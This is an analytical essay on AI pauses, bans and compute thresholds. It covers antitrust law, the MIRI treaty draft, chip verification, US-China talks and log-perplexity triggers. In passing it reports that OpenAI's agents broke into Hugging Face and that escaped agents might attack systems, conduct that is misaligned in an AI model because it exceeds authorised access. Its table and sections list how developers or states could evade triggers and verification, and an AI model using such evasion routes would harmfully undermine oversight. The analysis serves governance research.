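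Auditing could later help companies show restraint. In an assurance game, a company pauses only if it has good reason to believe that its rivals will too. An auditor inside each company could provide that reason by confirming that a training run had stopped. The auditors would need permission to share their findings with other companies, and they would have to examine the pace of work as well as the controls on it. So far, each company hires its own auditor, so rivals have reason to doubt a favourable report.

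### Competition law

American competition law makes it risky for rivals to turn general statements into firm terms. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", condemning them without examining their justification. Price-fixing and agreements to limit output are the standard examples, because cartels use both to raise prices. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, since rivals would be promising one another not to build or sell new models.

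Even under the rule of reason, courts may not accept safety as a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition gives better results. Felstead allows that a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

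The legal risk depends on how companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone deals with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they all sign a contract to stop, the risk is high. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor are easier to defend than a joint contract, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

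Felstead's most important point is that the measures that make a pause hold are also evidence of an illegal agreement. Companies need firm commitments, notice of one another's failures, verification and consequences for cheating. Each would help a prosecutor show that an agreement existed and what its terms were. The law therefore most strongly deters the measures that could solve either version of the two-company game.

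Companies could ask the competition authorities for advice in advance, but Just Security notes that this often takes months. The authorities' old guidelines on collaboration between competitors are no longer in force. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and Felstead would like these to specify when a pause for safety would be judged under the rule of reason. He thinks the cleanest remedy is a statute that requires every frontier developer to stop at specified capability levels, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

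None of this prevents a company from stopping alone. ABC News reported Altman as saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, and he was right. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay did not need one. Competition law is a good explanation for the lack of a joint pause with binding terms, but it does not excuse a company that ignores a danger in its own model.

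### Who gains from a slowdown

Courts distrust agreements to produce less because the companies involved usually profit from them, and critics make the same accusation about calls to slow AI. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), the technology journalist who reported this in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark and Amodei were sincere, but sincere people can also favour rules that benefit their company.

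EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) describes several ways the leading AI companies could gain from a slowdown. A voluntary slowdown might put off stricter laws, such as Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. The companies could use the time to earn back the cost of their current models. A pause could also give them a respectable explanation if progress were stalling.

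The last suggestion fits the evidence badly. Epoch's index was still rising at its post-2024 rate in September, and METR found that Anthropic was speeding up in the autumn. The others are plausible, especially for a joint slowdown that preserved the leaders' advantage. They are much weaker explanations of what OpenAI and Anthropic did alone, because a company that stops by itself lets its competitors gain on it and places no burden on them.

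Sacks made a similar distinction in September, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Both companies have since stopped some work. By his own test, that weakens the charge, but whether it still holds depends on how much they gave up.

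The companies say they have given up a lot through restraint. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". As an example, Tech Trenches quotes a post on X in which he says the company probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding Mythos back from February to June. Altman said OpenAI had postponed its share offering because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders have no figures to check them against. Anthropic did not postpone its own offering, which raised about $81 billion in November.

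Anthropic's share price is a poor guide to what its delay cost. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but the company joined a set of widely followed share indexes at the close of trading that day, so index funds had to buy. Investors could also have read about the delay in the prospectus a month earlier, so the price may already have reflected it.

A delay can also be expensive for a company and still do little for safety. Releasing its next model six weeks late may lose Anthropic customers, even if Lifland is right that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only days. In that case, the delay is some evidence of Anthropic's good faith but almost no evidence that it lowered the risk. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could make both easier to judge by publishing the original and actual start dates for pretraining, along with a list of the research that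 continued in between.

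## Restraint imposed by states

A government can make every developer in the country stop at the same time, whereas companies that agreed to stop together would risk breaking competition law. But governments face the same problem as companies on a larger scale, because each fears that the others will carry on. A legislature is enough for a national ban, but an international ban also needs a way for each state to check what the others are doing.

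### Four proposals

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams (2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Crowell & Moring describe it as banning the release of superintelligence, with the pause lasting until a federal agency exists to protect the public. A ban on release alone would let a company build a superintelligence and use it internally once the pause ended.

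The bill defines superintelligence by a list of abilities, including speeding up AI research, getting into secured systems without authorisation, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. If one ability were enough, the ban would probably cover existing models, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face. If all were required, a developer could avoid the ban by showing that its off switch works. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, plans a further bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. American courts could enforce such laws against American companies but not against a laboratory in Beijing, and the president would probably veto them.

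In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people have signed, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports developing it. It specifies no authority, penalty, or way to measure the scientific consensus.

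The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, drafted an international agreement the same year. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The agreement would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. People could keep using today's models. If a state defied the ban, members could go as far as sabotaging its AI facilities or attacking them militarily. Attacking a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous, so the plan depends on both leading states wanting it.

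In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a co-author of the draft argues that it has to cover the whole world because a superintelligence would threaten people everywhere, no matter who built it. Learning to build one safely might take a long time, and he argues that letting American companies race ahead of China would gain only a couple of months for that work.

More than two dozen researchers proposed a different kind of halt in a working paper in early October 2026. Three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, describe this "hardwired pause" in Mint. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips for running existing models. Some of the new chips could have the design and weights of one approved model built into their circuits. Owners would gradually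 retire the old chips, and training could stop for a decade or more while people kept using existing models. Scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared research in internationally governed "preserves".

Chips built for a single model already exist, but they are a poor investment while a better model arrives every few months. A pause would remove that drawback. Holliday points out in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the restriction would also stop an AI from training its own successor.

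### Tracking the chips

Both international plans depend on verification, meaning that one state can find out whether another is keeping its commitments. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists many claims that states might want to check, including those about which safety tests a developer has run and how people use a model. The computing power behind a model is among the easiest to check, because it comes from hardware that very few companies can make.

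*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes this supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three firms make that memory. A factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret today. Inspectors could therefore record new chips as they leave a handful of plants, and states could shut any plant that refused inspection. ASML's machines are also hard to hide, because shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Eichengreen and his co-authors.

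*The Closing Window* (2026) considers new chip production considerably easier to track than chips already sold, but warns that production would become much harder to monitor if the supply chain spread to more places. Fithian is more hopeful about a census of existing chips. He says a business that buys $10 million of computer equipment tells the tax authorities because it would otherwise lose a large deduction.

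That is a good argument about American businesses, but not about a government that wants to hide chips. The census would also have to be very thorough. If the world had 20 million AI chips and inspectors found 99 per cent of them, 200,000 would still be missing. By Fithian's estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on a little over half that many. Missing chips would be much less dangerous scattered among thousands of owners than together in one building, so inspectors would need to look hardest for large groups.

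### Detecting a training run

A state could declare all its chips and then use them for forbidden training. Fithian thinks a frontier run would be hard to disguise. He estimates that Astra's training took more than 100,000 chips four to six months, at a data centre larger than New York's Central Park. A state that cheated would have to use a similar number of chips for a long time while convincing everyone that they were being used to answer customers' questions.

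Inspectors would still need to tell training from inference. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes checking that known chips do only permitted work, reviewing training data, and automatically scanning users' prompts and the model's answers for forbidden research. The scanning would include all users' private conversations.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the companies, with read-only access to messages, code and records of chip use. Inspectors could then check fine details, such as whether AI was doing research by itself. But each country would have to show its most valuable trade secrets to its main rival, and thezvi says companies are already reluctant to show such secrets to evaluators they chose themselves. Fithian concedes that the technical tools are still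 in development and will take time to become solid.

### Small clusters and better algorithms

None of these checks covers chips that nobody knows about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes how a cheat could exploit this by developing better training methods on a small secret cluster, then using them in a larger run on monitored chips or in another secret data centre. Using a model to do research also takes relatively few chips, so the filters would give high confidence only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster.

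Clusters within MIRI's limit of 16 chips matter little at first, because 16 H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A hundred such clusters could do it in 18 days if they worked together over the internet without losing any time to communication. In practice they would lose a good deal of time, but researchers are working to reduce the loss.

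Better algorithms are a bigger problem. If a dangerous ability would take *R* times as much computing power as the cap allows, and algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, a permitted run could reach that ability after

*t* = log *R* / log *g*

years. The table gives *t* for several values of *R* and *g*.

| Computing power needed today, as a multiple of the cap | 1.8-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
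|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1 year |
| 100 | 7.8 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 11.8 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 15.7 years | 8.4 years | 5.1 years | 4 years |

Fithian's figures imply that Astra's training took roughly 10²⁷ operations, about 1,000 times MIRI's cap, if each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A permitted run could match Astra after about six years if efficiency tripled every year, or about four if it rose sixfold every year.

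These rates are very uncertain. The 2024 estimate of a tripling, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, has a 95 per cent interval of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. A sixfold rate is above that interval but below the tenfold estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list for the whole training process. A halt would probably slow the improvement, because researchers need computing power to test new methods, but nobody knows by how much. Running a model for longer on each problem can also raise its performance, and a cap on training would not prevent that.

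The same formula applies to the hardwired pause, with the cap replaced by the amount of computing power an evader could hide. If a dangerous model needed 1,000 times that amount, efficiency would have to less than double each year for the pause to last ten years. If efficiency tripled each year, the model would have to need about 59,000 times that amount for the pause to last as long. Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge that the pause's length depends on how fast efficiency improves, and a decade is near the optimistic end.

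States could respond by lowering the cap over time or by restricting research into better algorithms. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restricting such research among the powers that governments may need. This research is much harder to police than a data centre, because much of it consists of ideas and short pieces of code.

States could also set the cap low from the start. *AI breakout time* borrows a measure from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which was designed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The paper argues that a cap close to the danger level would give very little warning, because each new model speeds up work on the next and progress would be fastest just before that level. A low cap gives more warning but forbids more harmless work.

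### China

People who say that China would not comply may mean that it would never sign an agreement, or that it would sign and then cheat. Fithian responds to the worry about cheating by saying that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, so it could hardly hide enough to advance the frontier. Fithian is an advocate, and his argument becomes less reassuring each year as algorithms improve. When he and Holliday consider signing, they study only the case in which both governments want to pause as long as each can confirm that the other has paused. Their work shows how such governments might reach an agreement, but it doesn't show that the present governments want one.

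Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a time, which might encourage China to join. How dangerous this would be depends on the size of the American lead. If China were six months behind and kept moving at the same speed, a three-month pause would use up half the lead and a two-year pause would put China far ahead. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei thinks it is, and that America has other ways to slow China down.

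Amodei wants to maintain export controls on chips while America and China negotiate. The controls give America leverage, since China would have something to gain from a deal, but they also encourage China to build its own supply chain. Fithian says China has come closer to doing so than any other country and can already make the second-best type of lithography machine, though it still needs foreign parts. If it succeeds, America will lose its leverage and inspectors will lose the bottleneck that makes new chips easy to count. Verifying a deal by counting chips may therefore be most practical now, though this is also when the governments are least interested in doing it.

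Chinese officials also have reasons to be suspicious. A freeze at present levels would preserve America's lead, and a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai questions Anthropic's motives for raising the idea of a pause. An American offer would be more persuasive if it restricted American companies first.

### Delayed benefits

A halt would delay any medicine or discovery that only a stronger model could produce. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) replies that people could keep using today's models, which they have barely begun to explore and which might still transform science and medicine. This reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. Supporters of a halt can't argue that the next models would be powerful enough to endanger humanity and also assume that they would do little good.

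Whether a halt would save lives overall depends on how large the danger is and how much the halt reduces it. Suppose stronger AI would prevent a million deaths a year, so a ten-year halt would lead to 10 million more deaths. If the danger is the death of all 8 billion people, the halt saves more lives than it loses as long as it lowers the probability of that disaster by more than about an eighth of a percentage point. But if the worst realistic disaster would kill 10 million people, even a halt certain to prevent it would save only as many lives as it lost.

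A long ban therefore makes sense mainly to people who think extinction, or something close to it, is a real possibility. Those who reject all estimates of that probability, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, have no reason to accept a ban based on this calculation. The calculation also assumes that the ban works. If a ban only moved development to secret laboratories, people would lose the benefits and the danger might grow.

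### The jump when a halt ends

If a treaty limited training but factories kept making chips, developers would have a large stock of unused hardware when the limit was lifted. Writers on AI call this a hardware overhang. For example, during a three-year cap, the world's stock of training chips might triple every year while algorithms, slowed by the cap, only double in efficiency each year. Developers could then use 27 × 8 = 216 times as much effective computing power in a training run as before the cap.

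If effective computing power would normally have grown 12-fold a year, developers could make a little over two years of normal progress almost at once when a three-year cap ended. They would then be only about ten months behind where they would have been without the cap. Society would have had three years to prepare, but would then have to absorb the change quickly.

The hardwired pause has an advantage here because it stops the stock of training chips from growing and eventually shrinks it. On the same assumptions, only the eightfold gain in algorithms, equal to about ten months of normal progress, would be available to exploit when the pause ended. Factories would then need time to resume making training chips. Under any plan, governments could reduce the jump by raising the limit in stages, but they would have to maintain their agreement while every party had more to gain by leaving it.

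### Concentrated power and a halt without an end

Whoever decides which models a chip may run has great power over what people can do with computers. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the makers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. Fist and colleagues warn more generally against creating regulatory machinery that officials could misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. Some computer owners also object in principle to hardware that limits how they use their own machines.

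Supporters reply that the controls would apply to data centres. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues for a ban and expects minimal effects on consumer hardware. That is plausible at first, but if algorithms became 1,000 times as efficient, a job that once took 100,000 chips would take 100, and inspectors would have to watch universities and small firms. The longer a halt lasted, the more intrusive its enforcement would have to become. A race would also concentrate power if one company or state won it, and which concentration is worse depends partly on how much one trusts the officials who would run the halt.

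Halts that governments describe as temporary could also become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* connects this danger to hardware overhang. The longer a pause lasts, the larger the jump people will expect at the end, and the more reluctant they will be to lift it. They might keep extending the pause, or lift it too slowly to make much difference. The conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence would make it easy to keep a pause in place, since a minority of scientists could always deny that there was a consensus. By contrast, if the Sanders–Casar pause ended as soon as Congress set up an agency, it could end before the agency had learned to do its job.

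Many supporters of a ban would accept an indefinite halt if nobody found a safe way to proceed, but others want a limited one. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes that the United States and China temporarily pause frontier research, and Daniel Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers". Some supporters of a joint pause would therefore disagree about when to end it.

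### "Infeasible" and "undesirable"

Amodei's statement that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" combines two claims with different consequences. If a pause would be bad, governments shouldn't seek one even if everybody agreed to it. If it would be good but nobody can get agreement, they should try to remove the obstacles.

One of Amodei's reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That is a strong objection to stopping alone, but it largely disappears if those states stop too and others can verify it. His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would apply even to a pause that everyone joined. thezvi asks him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties, and presumes he would not. If so, better verification would not change his mind, and he would need stronger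 evidence for his belief that companies can build AI safely.

Amodei wants an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement. In a passage quoted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, he argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. A speed limit may be easier to accept than a halt, since both sides could keep developing AI. But it would be harder to check than a count of missiles, because inspectors would need detailed access to a company's research to judge how fast AI is improving itself.

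The White House opposes such limits on principle. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he conceded that AI has "some bad elements" that people must manage carefully, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. His position therefore seems closer to the view that a pause would be bad than to the view that one cannot be agreed. A verified agreement could in principle address his fear of losing the race with China, but not his view that regulation would stifle AI.

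Supporters of a ban reply that slowing down is not enough. Sanders says in Common Dreams that a driver heading for a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the accelerator. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI makes the more precise criticism there that Amodei's waiting periods of 60 to 90 days are too short and would let progress become dramatically faster than it is now. Yoon may well be right, because if each generation of models speeds up work on the next, a fixed wait limits how often the cycle can repeat but not how large each improvement can be.

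The ban's supporters have a weaker answer to the objection that governments will not agree. Holliday says political will may be the hardest part of the hardwired pause, though he expects that a serious AI-driven attack on infrastructure could change opinions quickly. A rushed agreement after a disaster would work better if engineers had already built the tools to verify it.

That is a reason to develop the tools now, even for people who doubt a halt would be wise. Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, but they still recommend work on verification. Their employer, the Institute for Progress, wants the American government to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability.

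### How far the talks have gone

Those talks began modestly. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange would take place by November.

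The governments used different names for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and the Chinese text uses AI. An American commitment on "superintelligence" is therefore not a commitment about the kind of system that Sanders and Casar want to ban.

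Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China opposed the restriction, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). The article, from a Chinese state newspaper, also reports that Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

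Accounts of the summit's outcome vary. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" should be treated with caution without official confirmation. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This rule would be valuable if both armies followed it, but it covers the use of AI, not its development.

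None of these reported terms would limit model training or let either country count the other's chips. The incident channel could still be useful, because a government that learned of escaped agents could warn the other before it mistook the agents' attacks for deliberate ones. Regular use might also build some of the trust needed for a stricter agreement. So far, the talks are closer to the bottom of Amodei's list of possible agreements than to a speed limit, and much further from a halt.

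The G20, a group of major economies that the United States chairs this year, has offered even less. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The administration wanted other countries to follow its AI policy while its own officials disagreed about strategy, according to *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in November that it was "past time" for international frameworks. But *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the American government had already cut back the agenda for the December summit. Trump and Xi were expected to hold their fourth meeting of the year there, and an agreement between them would matter more to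 frontier AI than a statement from all the members.

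## Setting the conditions in advance

OpenAI held back three times in 2026, each time after an incident or a worrying test result. By then, a company has committed money to a release and its critics are newly alarmed, so both are inclined to interpret the evidence in their own favor. They could instead agree beforehand on a trigger and what happens if a model meets it, so that the decision doesn't depend on how much the result surprises anyone.

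### If-then commitments

In 2024, Holden Karnofsky promoted this idea under the name "if-then commitments". If a model gains a specified dangerous ability, then its developer must hold it back until specified safeguards are in place. One of his examples was a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction.

People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can support the same rule. Suppose a rule requires safeguards only if a certain ability appears, which has probability *p*. If the safeguards would then prevent losses of *B* and cost *K*, the expected gain is *p*(*B* − *K*). This is positive for any *p* above zero as long as *B* is larger than *K*, so someone who expects the ability next month and someone who expects it in twenty years have the same reason to support the rule. They still have to agree about *B*, and the work of preparing tests is wasted if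 the ability never appears.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds at which they would act. By early 2025, most thresholds in companies' safety frameworks were based on model capabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

The "then" half of these if-then commitments has since weakened. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model.

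The "if" half has also caused trouble. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. In November 2026, METR found that the company's pace had roughly doubled in a year. METR's Ajeya Cotra then wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. But he said only that the company would report "in the coming weeks" on where it stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

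A numerical threshold would have helped, but it would not have settled the matter by itself. METR's estimate of the speed-up had an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so a threshold of "twice as fast" would have left room for argument unless the policy also specified what to do when the interval includes the threshold. A precise rule would have produced the same result for METR's own team, which had not expected much acceleration, and for Mowshowitz, who was not surprised at all.

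METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers who have not yet reached the frontier, is tighter. The developer chooses benchmark scores in advance and sets them low, because simple benchmarks are only a rough guide to danger. It also forecasts how much computing power its models would need to exceed those scores. If a model exceeds any of them, stricter measures come into force.

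### Choosing what to measure

A trigger for licensing or restraint should track danger closely and be measurable before the harm is possible. Most proposed measures meet only one of these conditions.

| Trigger | What it measures | When the figure is known | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic used to train the model | Before training starts | Use better algorithms, or move work to a stage the rule doesn't count |
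| Company spending | Size of the developer | When the company sets its budget | Split the company, or let a partner pay |
| Log-perplexity | Error in predicting text | During pretraining | Raise the error artificially, or improve the model afterwards |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Skill at a particular harmful task | Mostly after training | Test with a poor harness or a small budget |
| Share of research done by AI | How far AI has taken over the company's research | After the model has started work | Reclassify tasks, or rate them generously |

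Computing power is easy to count, but it is becoming a worse guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points to reasoning training, a stage after pretraining in which a model practises working through problems. For o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, this stage probably used less than a tenth of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-4o. If such training keeps yielding large gains for little computing power, a future model could stay far below a legal computing threshold and still exceed the level of ability it was meant to catch.

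Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends these thresholds on grounds of cost. Tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive, and a law with no threshold would require them for every new model, including those from start-ups. Using more computing power costs more, so a threshold limits the requirement to developers who can afford the tests. Both arguments are sound. Computing power and spending are reasonable ways to choose whose models to test, but neither is a good measure of whether a model is dangerous.

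Capability tests are the closest of the five to actual harm, but their results depend on how much computing power the tester lets an AI agent use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising this limit changes which tasks the agent can solve, and even how fast the frontier appears to move. A rule based on such a test therefore has to fix the limit, preferably at what a well-funded attacker could afford. Otherwise a developer could stay below the rule's threshold by testing with little computing power.

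The share of research done by AI is the measure most directly related to recursive self-improvement, but it depends heavily on definitions. In September, Anthropic proposed it as one of three measures for pacing, using a scale of automation from Epoch AI. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. The figure was over 90 per cent at the next level down, where AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. A trigger set at half of all research would have been well exceeded under this lower standard, but far from met at the 26 per cent that Claude led.

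Anthropic's other two measures were the computing power a company devotes to AI research and the quality of its oversight. Oversight covers how much of the agents' activity the company monitors, how long a review takes and how often reviewers flag something. These figures are of little use in deciding when to start a restriction, but they would help in deciding when to end one.

### Log-perplexity

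In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based on log-perplexity together with other measurements. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. If *q*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over a text of *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *q*₁ + ln *q*₂ + … + ln *q*_N)

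Perplexity is *e* raised to this power. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's prediction of the next token is, on average, as uncertain as a guess about a coin toss.

Natural logarithms give nats per token, and logarithms to base 2 give bits per token. OpenAI's figures are probably in nats, and are given that way in the table, because OpenAI treats log-perplexity as the same thing as cross-entropy loss, which machine-learning software normally computes with natural logarithms. The values come from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* and, for the last two rows, from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

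| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Above 45% | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
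| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% | More new abilities expected, of an unknown kind |

A legal limit would have to state the unit, because if the figures were in bits, GPT-3.5 would typically have given the right token a probability of 50 per cent instead of 37.

Prediction error falls smoothly as models grow, but engineers can't forecast what a model will be able to do at a given level of error. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that the new abilities would appear where they did, and Yudkowsky said that nobody on Earth had predicted it. Pachocki also doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for it.

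So a limit of 0.70 could only be a place to stop and test, and staying above it wouldn't show that a model was safe, because nobody knows where danger begins. Stops work better when they are close together, since fewer unknown abilities can then appear between them. With a stop every 0.02, developers would have tested five times between GPT-4's level and 0.80. Even then, they would have found the new hacking skills only if they had looked for them, so the tests at each stop need to be broad.

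Pachocki wants developers to stay within each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He thinks this is urgent because AI could bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession "as soon as 2027", and he doubts that monitoring will improve as quickly. However, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he named neither a first limit nor a date.

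The proposal has two advantages. A developer can measure perplexity during pretraining, before the model has learned to act as an agent. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power does not account for. Cotra, who welcomed OpenAI's disclosure, calls perplexity a natural basis for limits and hopes other companies will publish their own figures.

### Objections to a perplexity limit

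The most serious objection is that much of AI's progress now comes after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own chart shows little change in log-perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, even though the company developed its reasoning models in those years. Log-perplexity then improved sharply in 2026. A limit based on this measure alone would have captured almost none of the earlier progress.

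Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress such a limit would leave untouched, using 19 open reasoning models released over 18 months. He fitted a line that predicts each model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index from its release date and the log-perplexity of the pretrained model it was built on. With log-perplexity held constant, scores rose 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent (95 per cent interval: 35 to 75) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall.

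On those figures, a cap on log-perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. At 6.9 points a year, the 17-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra would have taken about two and a half years instead of 13 months. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. It may also overstate the slowdown, because a company that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving its models.

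Scores from different companies are not yet comparable, as Microsoft's head of AI has objected, partly because each company splits text into tokens differently. If two models have the same total error of 800 nats on a document, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. That gap is as wide as the one between GPT-3.5 and the level where the new hacking skills appeared. Dividing the total error by the number of characters would fix this, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind. But a model trained mostly on text like that in the test would still have an advantage. OpenAI measures its models on a fixed sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and no other company has published figures.

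The shape of OpenAI's curve may also be partly an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, and its newer models may have seen more code in training. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve, though he mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits up text with GPT-4o, which the chart may not correct for. In the open models, Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and other text, which gives some reassurance about the choice of code but not about the size of OpenAI's sample.

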